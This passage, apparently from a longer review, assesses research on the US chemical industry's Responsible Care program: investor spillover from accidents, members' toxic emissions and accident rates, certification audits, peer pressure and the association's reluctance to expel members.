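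If reassurance was the mechanism, each member paid for something that mostly benefited others. Companies outside the program were as well protected from members' accidents as those that joined, so they had good reason to free-ride. Reassurance also weakens the motive for policing, because a company that expects to lose almost nothing when a competitor's plant explodes has little reason to worry about how the competitor runs it.

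### How secure the result is

Barnett and King's models explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in returns. Most of what moves a share in a given week has nothing to do with chemical accidents, so an effect can be real even if it accounts for very little of the movement in prices.

The small number of accidents is a more serious weakness. Only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and at an average of about 330 observations per accident, they represent just three or four accidents. About 16 more took place between Bhopal and 1990, and more than 70 after that. Shares in related companies tend to move together, so hundreds of companies' reactions to one accident are not independent evidence. Yet the published margins of error are about as narrow as they would be if every observation were independent. Kalra and colleagues dealt with this problem by combining companies into portfolios,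 and even the losses after Bhopal were then only weakly significant.

The comparison between members and non-members relies on even fewer accidents. Members had most of the accidents before 1990, and the published averages imply that non-members had only about four. Those few cases underlie both the estimate that members' accidents used to do more harm and the finding that the program removed this difference. One unusual week in the stock market could have changed the result considerably.

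Federal rules also changed between Bhopal and the first Responsible Care code. The 1986 act required factories to report their toxic releases, beginning with those of 1987, which gave outsiders a source of information about chemical plants other than the association. And once Congress had acted, investors may have had less reason to expect another accident to lead to a new law. Either change could have reduced spillover in the 1990s, even without Responsible Care.

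Barnett and King partly addressed this with a version of their analysis that allowed the average return to differ by year. The shift in favor of accidents at members remained, at 1.43 points. A law that reduced the reaction to all accidents equally could not have produced this shift. However, members tended to work in lines of business with more toxic emissions, so outsiders may have learned more from the new reports about members than about other companies.

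Barnett and King also tested another possibility, that people forgot about Bhopal. They added the number of days since the disaster to their models, and then the logarithm of that number, which allows memory to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. Neither had a significant effect, so they found no sign that alarm had gradually worn off. But the logarithm was strongly correlated with whether an accident came before or after Bhopal, and in some models including it made the increase after the disaster less significant.

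The main findings held after a statistical correction for differences between the companies that chose to join and those that did not. The correction also suggested that the companies most inclined to join, for reasons the data did not capture, tended to lose more from other companies' accidents.

Spillover was probably greater in the late 1980s than in the 1990s. The estimate for the years before Bhopal is much weaker on its own, but the accounts of executives and insurers support it. The data fit the idea that members' reassurance caused the later decline, but they are too limited to establish it.

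### Who gained from membership

If everyone shared the benefit, it is unclear why companies paid to take part. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) tested two explanations with ten years of data on the chemical industry. Companies might join for a benefit that only members receive, or they might join to keep alive a program that helps the whole industry. The evidence favored the second explanation.

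Self-interest can explain this, as in Segerson and Dawson's result, if members had more to lose than other companies from the program's collapse. Lenox's earlier working paper describes the companies that stayed out as mostly small or with little chemical production. Outsiders would hardly notice their absence, so these companies could free-ride without endangering the program. Barnett and King's hint that members were more exposed to other companies' accidents also supports this explanation.

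The evidence on volatility, or how widely a share's price swings, is less clear. Barnett (2007), in *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush*, found that chemical companies' shares became more volatile after Bhopal. After Responsible Care began, volatility fell for members but not for non-members. Shareholders generally regard volatile shares as riskier, so steadier prices would be a benefit of joining that only members received.

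This is hard to reconcile with Barnett and King's finding that members gained no special protection, but that study measured average losses in the five days after particular accidents, while volatility reflects every kind of news. Members' shares could have become steadier because investors knew more about these companies, even if the shares fell as much as others when a competitor had an accident. The companies that joined also differed from those that did not, and their shares might have become less volatile without the program. Together, the two results leave it uncertain how much members benefited privately, and therefore how strong the temptation to free-ride was.

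### Accidents that help competitors

A company may lose when a competitor has an accident, but it may also gain by winning customers from a plant that has had to close. Brown, Corbet and colleagues (*Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*) later looked for both effects in 60 US chemical incidents between 2000 and 2013. They compared each company at fault with its closest competitors, 580 in all.

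After incidents with fewer than ten casualties (deaths and injuries), competitors' shares rose about 0.1% over five trading days and 0.8% over thirty. After incidents with 10 to 99 casualties, competitors' shares fell about 1.5% over five days. After the two incidents with at least a hundred casualties, they fell 2.3% over five days and about 5% over thirty. These figures are only a rough guide, because just twelve incidents had ten or more casualties and many of the paper's test statistics have the opposite sign from the returns they are supposed to test.

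Even so, the results suggest another explanation for the near-zero spillover that Barnett and King found for the 1990s. The average accident in their study injured three or four people, which Brown and colleagues would class as minor. Competitors' gains after minor accidents could have offset their losses after serious ones, so the near-zero average doesn't show that the collective penalty had vanished. A company that profits slightly from a rival's minor accidents has no financial reason to prevent them. It would want to prevent only accidents serious enough to alarm people about the whole industry, which are rare and hard to foresee.

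Lawsuits can have a clearer effect on conduct. According to *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (2024), companies whose industry peers faced high-profile environmental lawsuits later reduced their own chemical releases, compared with a control group, and disclosed more about pollution. Their financial performance declined, probably because of the cost of the reductions. They also attracted more negative reports about their environmental record, so they had reason to fear being sued next. But a lawsuit threatens a company with a penalty for its own pollution, so it can lower that risk by cleaning up its own plants, regardless of what its competitors do.

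### Where the group ends

In all of these studies, the researchers had to decide in advance which companies might share a penalty. Barnett and King used official industry codes, while Kalra and colleagues also considered which chemicals a company handled. The people who impose the penalty may group companies differently.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the company had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated pollution tests, also hurt other German carmakers. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared sales before and after the scandal and modelled what buyers would pay for different cars. They found that the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles fell by $2,057 on average, and that these companies' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. These estimates are based on what buyers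 did, so they do not depend on investors having guessed the damage correctly.

The affected companies were competitors with their own brands and engineers, but they shared Volkswagen's nationality. A 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which Barnett and King cite, suggests that car buyers have also treated American manufacturers as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's shares did.

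If outsiders group companies by country or product, a company cannot escape a collective penalty just by leaving a trade association. It has to change how people group it, which may be much harder than passing an audit. Such grouping can also make self-policing harder, because the companies that suffer for one another's failures may not belong to any common organization that could prevent those failures.

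## Plant records of pollution and accidents

Records of emissions and accidents show more directly than share prices whether Responsible Care changed chemical plants, because share prices depend on what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. Members of the program did not cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and may have cut them more slowly. The effect on accidents is less clear. Two economists estimate that the program prevented about two-thirds of the serious accidents that members would otherwise have had, but this figure depends heavily on a statistical model.

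### The Toxics Release Inventory

The pollution data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register that grew out of the 1986 act. Companies supply the figures themselves. King and Lenox explain that a factory must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a given year, makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses 10,000 pounds.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the list includes both food coloring and phosgene, once a chemical weapon, and a simple total of pounds would be misleading. They based the weights on the federal thresholds for reporting an accidental spill, which are one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, which is fairly harmless. Each weight is one divided by the threshold, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Experts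 disagree about such weights, and a rival set from Purdue University correlates only weakly with the one King and Lenox chose, but their findings were the same with either set.

Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each narrow line of business in each year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

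E* = a + b₁s + b₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its number of employees, and a, b₁ and b₂ come from data on all plants in that line of business. The difference between a plant's actual emissions and E* shows whether it is dirtier or cleaner than normal for its size and products. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

### Which companies joined

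King and Lenox applied this method to 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants.

Larger companies, better-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members. King and Lenox identified the better-known companies by asking business students whether they recognized a company's name or brands. This fits Olson's theory that members with the most at stake will provide a common good.

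Members also tended to work in more polluting lines of business, and their plants emitted more than similar plants belonging to other companies. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but companies with poor records also have the most to learn from their peers, which could be why they joined. King and Lenox note that members may also have reported their emissions more fully.

Membership figures show that the companies that joined or left in the six years after 1990 were much like those that stayed. Clean companies did not leave to escape the industry's reputation, nor did dirty ones rush to join. A clean company had little to gain by leaving, because few outsiders could have verified that it was cleaner than its former partners.

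### Whether members cleaned up faster

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to what was normal for their size and products. The gap was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year, but statistically significant. It held for companies and for individual plants.

King and Lenox then used a method called fixed effects, which compares each company with itself at other times. This removes the effect of any constant difference between companies, such as a habit of careful reporting. With this method, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. But the method can detect an effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the program was harmless, and no evidence that it helped.

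Adding data from 1987 to 1989 made it possible to compare long-standing members with their own earlier record. Non-members' weighted emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members' fell less than 2 points faster. This gap remained significant with fixed effects. King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster than they had before the program, but their results for individual plants show that improvement at member plants did accelerate, by about 6 points a year, or 11 with fixed effects, compared with 13 and 19 at other plants.

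They suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve non-members than members, perhaps by drawing activists' and officials' attention to the companies outside it. The comparison has a short baseline, though, because plants had been reporting for only three years when the program's first code took effect. Members may also have had fewer cheap improvements left to make. Emissions often fall in a single step when a company installs a scrubber or a new process, and the models explain at most 7% of the overall variation in improvement.

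The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Members' emissions fell too, but King and Lenox found no evidence that membership had hastened the decline.

### Correcting for the choice to join

Companies chose whether to join, so any difference between members and non-members may reflect their reasons for joining as well as the effects of the program. This problem, called self-selection, could bias the results in either direction. The program would look worse than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution, and better than it was if they joined because they already planned to reduce it.

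Economists often deal with self-selection by finding an instrumental variable, something that changes the chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow must do some of what Responsible Care requires whether or not it joins. Membership then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana would then enter the program even though nothing about that plant had changed.

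An invented example shows how the estimate works. Suppose that pressure on a company's other plants raises a plant's chance of being in the program from 40% to 60%, and that plants whose chance is raised this way pollute 2% more on average. Only a fifth of them are members because of the pressure, so if membership accounts for the whole difference, it must raise pollution by 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%. If the pressure also changes pollution by 1% other than through membership, the estimate will be off by 5 percentage points, because that 1% is divided by 0.2 too.

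Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. For companies with several plants, their instruments were the characteristics of the company's other plants. For the full sample, they used the share of plants in the same industry that took part and whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care began. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so joining would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

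A program to prevent pollution could increase it if membership protects companies from outside pressure. King and Lenox compare this protection to insurance. A member accused of damaging the environment can answer that it followed accepted practice, so it may put less effort into reducing emissions.

The size of the increase is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and only some versions of their model showed significant increases, of 7% to 9%. In a simple comparison of the same data, pollution was about 20% higher at member plants, so most of that gap came from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't.

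Their method also assumes that a company does not apply what it learns at one plant to its others. If Dow's engineers solved a problem in New Jersey and used the solution in Louisiana, the instrument would directly affect pollution in Louisiana. The draft's statistical checks showed no sign of this, but such checks can miss it.

The draft also looks for a group of members that reduced pollution while others free-rode, as in Segerson and Dawson's model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the effect of membership did not depend on the size of the plant or company, although large companies would be the obvious candidates. The effect did depend on how dirty a plant already was. Cleaner plants were more likely than dirtier ones to pollute more as members, while some of the dirtiest may have improved. Significant reductions appeared at only about 1% of member plants.

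Neither version shows a reduction in pollution, and even the more favorable one is consistent with an average reduction of no more than about 2%.

### Accidents at member plants

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) combined the emissions register with accident records from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or hospitalized at least three. They estimated that, among 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

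Member plants had more accidents than other plants. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give the raw rates and the model's predictions. The table shows both as accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members without the program, predicted | Members with the program, predicted |
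|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process safety accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The 69% cut is the drop from 4.31 to 1.32. The 4.31 is the model's estimate of how many accidents members would have had if they had stayed out, not an observed count.

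Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated two equations together, one for whether a company joined and one for whether a plant had an accident. They allowed the unrecorded influences on joining and on accidents to be related, since a company that handles unusually dangerous reactions might be both more eager to join and more prone to accidents. They found such a relationship, which implies that the companies that joined were more dangerous than their records alone would suggest. After allowing for this hidden danger, they estimated that the members' accident rate, though higher than that of non-members, was much lower than it would have been if they had not joined.

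The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to install equipment to control these pollutants, so Responsible Care's pollution code would add less of a burden for companies that emitted a lot of them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the equipment has little to do with accidents. It burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, whereas safety depends on things like machine guards and pressure control.

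They also think the program could plausibly have made plants safer. Chief executives had to sign the yearly self-assessment and answer to peers about it, which may have drawn their attention to hazards they had neglected.

### Doubts about the accident estimate

The estimated reduction is statistically significant at the 10% level but narrowly misses the 5% level that researchers usually require. If Responsible Care had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. The estimate for fatal accidents is not close to significant even at the 10% level.

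The predictions for different types of accident also contradict one another. Process safety accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes are a subset of all serious accidents, so members could not have had 6.70 of them per 100 plants and only 4.31 serious accidents in total. The program also could not have prevented 5.75 accidents in the subset but only 2.99 overall, unless it caused accidents of other kinds. The two sets of predictions are imprecise and come from separate models, so they need not agree exactly. But a disagreement this large suggests that the estimated size of the reduction is unreliable.

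Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares each member plant with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics. It gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. That would still be a cut of almost 30%, from 2.25 to the members' actual rate of 1.59. Matching cannot correct for differences missing from the data, so if those differences made members more dangerous, the true reduction was larger. The estimate of 2.99 depends on the model measuring those differences correctly.

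Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) later tried to repeat the analysis with newer data, covering 1995 to 2010. In an unpublished appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, they ran a similar model and found no significant reduction in accidents at member plants over the whole period. They estimated that membership was associated with more accidents from 1995 to 2004, though not significantly, and with fewer from 2005 to 2010, significant only at the 10% level.

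The instrument's relationship to joining was also different. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, companies with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. In the appendix they were less likely to join, and the relationship was weak. Li and colleagues had predicted a negative relationship in their 2014 draft, because companies already paying for compulsory controls would not want the extra cost of a voluntary program. Either direction is plausible, so it is hard to be confident in an estimate that depends on one of them.

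The original study covers earlier years, so these later results do not refute it. Li and colleagues suggest that Responsible Care may have reduced accidents at first, before the rest of the industry caught up. The program probably did not make members' plants more dangerous, and may have made them safer in its first decade, but the 69% figure is too uncertain to use as a measure of the improvement.

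### Compulsory certification as a natural experiment

In 2005, members were first required to undergo outside audits, which gave researchers another way to test the program. They could compare the change at member plants with the change over the same years at plants of other chemical companies, which did not face the requirement. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the two groups and trends that affect both, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

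In Li and colleagues' 2014 draft, member plants had 32 serious accidents in the ten years before 2005 and 23 in the six years from 2005, so their yearly average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. At other plants the average rose from 5.9 to 6.0. The members' average therefore rose by about half an accident a year more than the other plants' average, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The published study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It adjusted for government inspections and other factors, and again showed no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

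Accidents were so rare that certification could have halved them at member plants without producing a statistically significant result. In the 2014 draft, member plants averaged only 0.81 accidents a year per 100 plants, and the margin of error for certification's effect ran from about 0.4 fewer to about 0.6 more.

Emissions are easier to study because plants report them every year. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several statistical assumptions.

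Their earlier drafts were more favorable. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported a significant decline in emissions at certified plants in a preliminary version that May. By the December draft, the effect was significant in only one of the main models, which measured emissions in pounds, and only at the 10% level. When Vidovic and colleagues measured proportional changes, certified plants improved no faster than others on average, although they showed some signs of improvement in 2009 and 2010. Member plants emitted more to begin with, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds from them. Li and colleagues cited the early result in 2014 as evidence that certification reduces pollution even if it does not reduce accidents, but the published findings do not support that contrast.

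A possible reason for the lack of effect is that the auditors certify management systems, not emissions, so a dirty plant with a well-documented system can pass.

The test is also less clear-cut because the association approved certification in 2002, which gave companies three years to prepare, and some improvements may have come before the official start. Li and colleagues write in the 2014 draft that the association refused to give them membership data despite repeated calls and emails. They assumed that companies on both the 2001 and 2005 lists were members throughout, and they removed companies that left in between from the later years of the data. If the prospect of an audit drove the worst performers out of the association, this design would not detect it.

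### Why accidents and pollution might differ

The contrast between accidents and pollution may partly reflect uncertain estimates. If it is real, the simplest explanation is that a company pays for its own accidents, which destroy equipment, stop production and raise insurance and legal costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the US chemical industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and use a figure of $26 million for the property damage from one accident. By contrast, some of the chemicals in the emissions register had no limit on their release, so a company that released less of them did not necessarily save money.

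Safety may also have been cheaper to improve than emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent some accidents by paying attention and reorganizing work, and that workers have their own reasons to cooperate. To reduce emissions, a company usually has to redesign a process or buy treatment equipment. A code that requires plans, audits and signatures is better suited to correcting neglect than to getting a company to make an unprofitable investment.

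Both explanations limit what the accident result can show about a collective penalty. In the example of ten parties, care cost each party more than it saved, so they needed an outside reason to take care. Companies need no such reason to take precautions that save them more than they cost. Fear of the public's reaction may have led the association to create the program, which then reminded managers of hazards that were already costing them money. Such a reminder would be useful, but it would not show that companies will bear a net cost to protect their shared reputation. Li and colleagues make the related point in the 2014 draft that if safety is in every plant's own interest, members and non-members will both pursue it, and an outside audit will add little.

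Visibility may matter too. An explosion makes the news and may alarm people about every chemical company, while routine emissions are one entry among thousands in a public database. Companies that wanted to protect the industry's name would therefore give priority to preventing accidents. This is an inference that the studies of plant records do not test, and one of their results counts slightly against it. If visibility mattered, fatal accidents should have fallen most, because they attract the most attention, but their estimated reduction of about 55% was the smallest of the three and was not statistically significant. That estimate is especially uncertain because fatal accidents were also the rarest kind.

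### How spillovers could shrink while pollution did not

Share-price spillovers fell after 1990 because investors reacted differently to accidents, and routine emissions need not have affected that reaction. Safer plants at member companies could also have reassured investors, but this is a weak explanation because the size of the accident reduction is doubtful and investors would have had to know about it. They would not have learned of it from member plants' actual accident rate, which was higher than that of other plants.

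The decline in the industry's total emissions may have helped. People who judge the industry as a whole would see pollution falling, whichever companies were responsible for the decline. Members might then have been free-riding on the faster improvement of companies outside the program, the reverse of what the association's leaders feared. However, falling emissions would have softened the reaction to accidents at all companies, whereas spillovers shrank mainly for accidents at members.

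A better explanation for the difference is that the association improved people's opinion of its members without reducing their pollution. King and Lenox warn that a common code can also act as a "smoke screen". If each company responded to public pressure in its own way, outsiders could learn something by comparing the responses. A common code makes it harder to tell good performers from bad ones because every member adopts the same principles and practices.

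Membership can hide a company's poor performance only while outsiders find it difficult to check what members do. From the late 1980s onwards, anyone could in principle look up a chemical plant's emissions. But to discover that members were dirtier than comparable companies, King and Lenox had to weight 246 chemicals by toxicity, match thousands of plants to employment records and estimate normal emissions for every line of business. Few of a plant's neighbors or a company's shareholders could have done the same.

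## Peer pressure, audits and expulsion inside the program

A chemical company's competitors could judge how well it ran its plants better than its neighbors or shareholders could. They understood the processes, and under Responsible Care their executives met regularly. Interviews and documents from the 1990s show that members used these meetings to encourage, help and sometimes embarrass companies that were falling behind. But members had no strong way to punish those companies, and there is no record that the US association ever expelled a company for neglecting the codes.

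### Meetings of executives

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's outline of the program provides for regional "Executive Leadership Groups", in which companies' senior representatives met periodically. They reviewed draft codes, discussed members' progress on existing ones and identified where a member needed help from the association or another company.

King and Lenox write that the association considered shaming its most effective means of pressure. An executive whose company was behind would be embarrassed in front of other chief executives, even at a closed meeting. The association also held thousands of other meetings and forums a year, where leading companies could find lagging ones and negotiate with them. By the late 1990s it was taking what one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, contacting slow members and offering them help.

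At first, executives had little reliable information to compare because companies assessed themselves. Nash reports that in 1996 the board decided to give the names of lagging companies to its Responsible Care committee. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. In 2000 the board approved a ranking of all 191 members on parts of their performance, so it took about twelve years before every member could see who was last.

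It is unclear how much the embarrassment achieved. The Australian legal scholar Neil Gunningham interviewed more than 40 people from industry, government and local communities in Australia, and about a third as many in the United States. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) found only anecdotal evidence that companies shamed one another, and no evidence about the effect. *Environmental Management Systems and Community Participation* (Gunningham, 1998) describes large chemical companies as "extremely vulnerable" to shaming because they have public names to protect. Many smaller companies are unknown to the public, and some are barely profitable, so they have less to fear from a bad reputation and less money to spend on avoiding one.

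Larger companies could reach these firms by offering help. In the example of ten parties, the most exposed member may have as much reason to pay for advice as for monitoring. An offer of help also gives a company no reason to leave, though advice alone will not persuade it to make an unprofitable investment. The association has kept this approach, and slides from the American Chemistry Council (2014) list "mutual assistance" and peer learning among the program's features.

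### Why the association did not expel members

Gunningham found no documented case in North America of a company losing its membership over Responsible Care. Twenty years later, Li and colleagues wrote in their 2014 draft that the US association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

One explanation is antitrust law, which limits how competitors can punish one another. Andrew King mentions this obstacle in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, but he writes that the association later designed a system to discipline and help companies that did not comply.

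Antitrust law cannot be the whole explanation, because another American trade association did expel companies. According to Nash, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, adopted its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the 1992 deadline for their self-assessments. In 1995 it expelled three that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine that refused an on-site audit. A refusal to be checked is easier to prove than poor performance, and an expulsion based on it is probably easier to defend in court. The chemical manufacturers' association could have required the same of its members, but it left outside reviews optional until it adopted compulsory certification.

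Fear of losing members is a better explanation. A trade association depends on its members' dues, and Nash points out that a company under pressure to improve may quit. Some reportedly did after the association started to press laggards in 1996, although it maintains that it expelled nobody. Gunningham had described this dilemma two years earlier. If the association kept its standards low, the program would achieve little, and if it raised them, many members would leave.

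The distributors' association could be stricter because its members had customers and suppliers to satisfy. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with a careless one. Many distributors were tired of a different audit for each supplier and wanted a single audit that all suppliers would accept. Dow, ExxonMobil, Shell and four other manufacturers still thought the audit was too weak, because it only confirmed that a distributor had written procedures. They negotiated an additional inspection of how the distributor's workers actually unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks, and a group of 18 manufacturers paid for it.

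Chemical companies checked their distributors more thoroughly than they checked one another, and they had better reasons to. A manufacturer may be liable if a distributor spills its product, so it gets much of the benefit when the distributor is careful. It can also end a contract without its competitors' cooperation. Gunningham reports that Dow audited new customers before agreeing to supply them with hazardous materials. But he adds that a manufacturer may hesitate to drop a cheap supplier unless it is confident its competitors would do the same.

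### What the peer reviewers checked

From the mid-1990s, a member could also volunteer for a review by a team of outsiders, including someone from the local community, and managers from other chemical companies. A consulting firm, Verrico Associates, assembled the teams. According to Nash, the reviewers interviewed panels of staff from different departments, asking, for example, how the company assessed the risks of its existing products. They also walked around the plant questioning employees at random, and spoke to neighbors, suppliers and distributors. Chemical Processing's *Raising the Bar on Performance* describes a review at Arch Chemicals in which residents from the company's advisory panels helped interview executives at headquarters and staff at plants in Louisiana and Kentucky.

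Like the later auditors, the reviewers checked only a company's management system. They would confirm that the company had a written plan for a transport accident, for example, but would not test the plan. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

This made the reviews more useful to a company that wanted to improve than to peers who wanted to find out which companies were careless. A careless company could decline the review, or accept it and keep the findings private. The Canadian association was less protective of its members. When it tested a similar review in the early 1990s, two of the four reviewers came from outside the company, preferably including one from its local advisory panel. The association also expected the company to report the results to its neighbors. Ford was not satisfied with the American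 version. In 1999 it told its main suppliers to obtain certification to the international standard ISO 14001, and in early talks with the American association it insisted on an independent audit.

### Uneven adoption

Members differed widely in how seriously they took the codes. Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld (1999), in *Industry codes as agents of change*, studied 16 companies, all of them mid-sized. Nash later summarized the four types of response they had found:

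- "Drifters" said that the program had little effect on them, and mostly wrote down what they already did.
- "Promoters" used it mainly to advertise a strong environmental reputation.
- "Adopters" found it a valuable tool and involved product managers, designers and marketing staff.
- "Leaders" already had strong practices but put significant money and senior managers' time into going further.

Despite these differences, all 16 companies demanded more of their distributors than before and had systems for auditing the firms that transported their chemicals. Virtually all had involved employees more in community relations, which many interviewees thought was the program's whole purpose. Responsible Care had a more uniform effect on how companies dealt with outsiders than on how they ran their plants, where much depended on what managers already believed. This is consistent with Barnett and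 King's suggestion that the program worked by reassuring people, but it is only modest evidence for it, because the companies were describing themselves and the study dates from 1995, before the association began to press laggards.

Commitment at headquarters did not always reach the plants. Gunningham thought that perhaps a majority of the industry's employees, including middle managers, had never heard of Responsible Care or barely knew what it involved. LaPlante cites an international trade union survey in which 35% of the union employees contacted were unaware of it. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that many member companies were doing almost nothing about their environmental records and were erasing the gains made by companies such as DuPont (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

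### The telephone tests

Robert Roland, a former president of the association, had invited the public to "track" the industry rather than trust it. U.S. PIRG, the campaign group that published LaPlante's report, took up the invitation by telephoning members' plants in 1992 and 1998.

For the 1998 test, U.S. PIRG chose up to ten plants with the largest reported toxic releases in each of 25 states, and reached 187 in total. Callers asked for the person the company had named as its contact under the federal disclosure law, and tried at least three times. They had seven questions, including which chemicals the plant had handled that might cause cancer or birth defects, whether it had had transport accidents in the past five years, and whether it had published its emergency plans. They did not say they worked with U.S. PIRG, because in trial calls plant staff had been less forthcoming, and sometimes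 hostile, when callers did.

| Result in 1998 | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Callers could not reach anyone to answer the questions | 72 | 39% |
| The contact answered none of the questions | 33 | 18% |
| The contact answered some | 40 | 21% |
| The contact answered all seven | 42 | 22% |

The group scored generously, counting partial answers as complete and not checking whether answers were true. A contact in Georgia laughed at the first question and said, "You're kidding, right?" One in Delaware tracked down the caller at work and threatened to discredit him. Others were friendly and mailed extra material. In Institute, West Virginia, where a Union Carbide plant had released toxic gas soon after Bhopal, callers never managed to speak to the company's contact.

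LaPlante gives no figures for 1992, but Li and colleagues repeat some from a later work by Prakash. The group called 192 plants with nine questions. Of these plants, 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. The share that answered every question therefore roughly doubled by 1998, although LaPlante presents the second test as evidence that little had changed. The second test had fewer questions, so the increase may not mean that plants had become more open. The share that callers could reach rose only from 58% to 61%.

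Neither test can show whether Responsible Care made companies more open, because the group did not call plants outside the program. The group was also campaigning for a law that would force companies to publish much of the information it asked for, some of which may have been commercially sensitive. Its list includes two plants owned by a maker of fishing boats and one owned by a sportswear company, so some of the plants may not have been in the association.

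Still, members had promised to respond to community concerns, and a plant's contact person could at least have returned a call. The association could have run the same check on its members for very little money. The results also suggest a limit to the community work that Howard and colleagues found almost everywhere. Companies met regularly with advisory panels that, LaPlante complains, they had picked themselves, but they were less likely to answer a stranger who telephoned.

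### Shared norms or outside enforcement

Scholars disagreed about whether a program that relied on persuasion could succeed. Rees's *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry* (1997) treated Responsible Care as the leading example of environmental regulation by an industry association. King and Lenox cite Rees among those who think such programs can spread new norms until members want what the group wants. For instance, chemical companies had traditionally thought their responsibility ended at the plant fence, but the codes extended it to a product's whole life. A manager who came to accept this wider responsibility would need less policing.

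A former member of an outside panel that advised the association gives some support to this hopeful view. In *Environmental Ethics*, he credits the companies behind the program with a considerable achievement and recalls that the plants he visited were impressive. But the association supplied the statistics he saw, and the panel also set out complaints in a farewell message in July 2001.

Gunningham saw a collective-action problem that moral pressure could not solve. He thought companies might be free-riding, or might have an "assurance problem", in which a company is willing to do its share but holds back because it cannot be sure that others will do theirs. The three parties in the earlier example have this problem, since each takes care only as long as the others do. Reliable information about other members might be enough to keep companies with an assurance problem cooperating, whereas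 a free-rider will change only if it loses something by shirking.

The US association did not provide that information for most of the 1990s, and it never imposed much of a penalty. Gunningham therefore wanted the government to set minimum standards for all chemical companies and to step in when the industry failed to enforce its own code. He also wanted a separate body to manage Responsible Care, because the associations running it spent much of their effort fighting new regulations. A US official told him that the American association was "absolutely the worst body to implement it".

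The evidence mostly favors Gunningham. Norms for dealing with distributors and local communities did change, but companies had commercial and public-relations reasons to make those changes anyway. Where the codes called for costly changes inside plants, members did not cut pollution faster than other companies. Still, Gunningham and Rees agreed on more than this suggests. In a 1997 joint article, they argued that self-regulation can work in some settings, and they discussed both "industrial morality" and the roles of government and outside groups. Both had in mind the example of the American nuclear industry, which had a much stronger inspection system.

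### Fewer planned inspections

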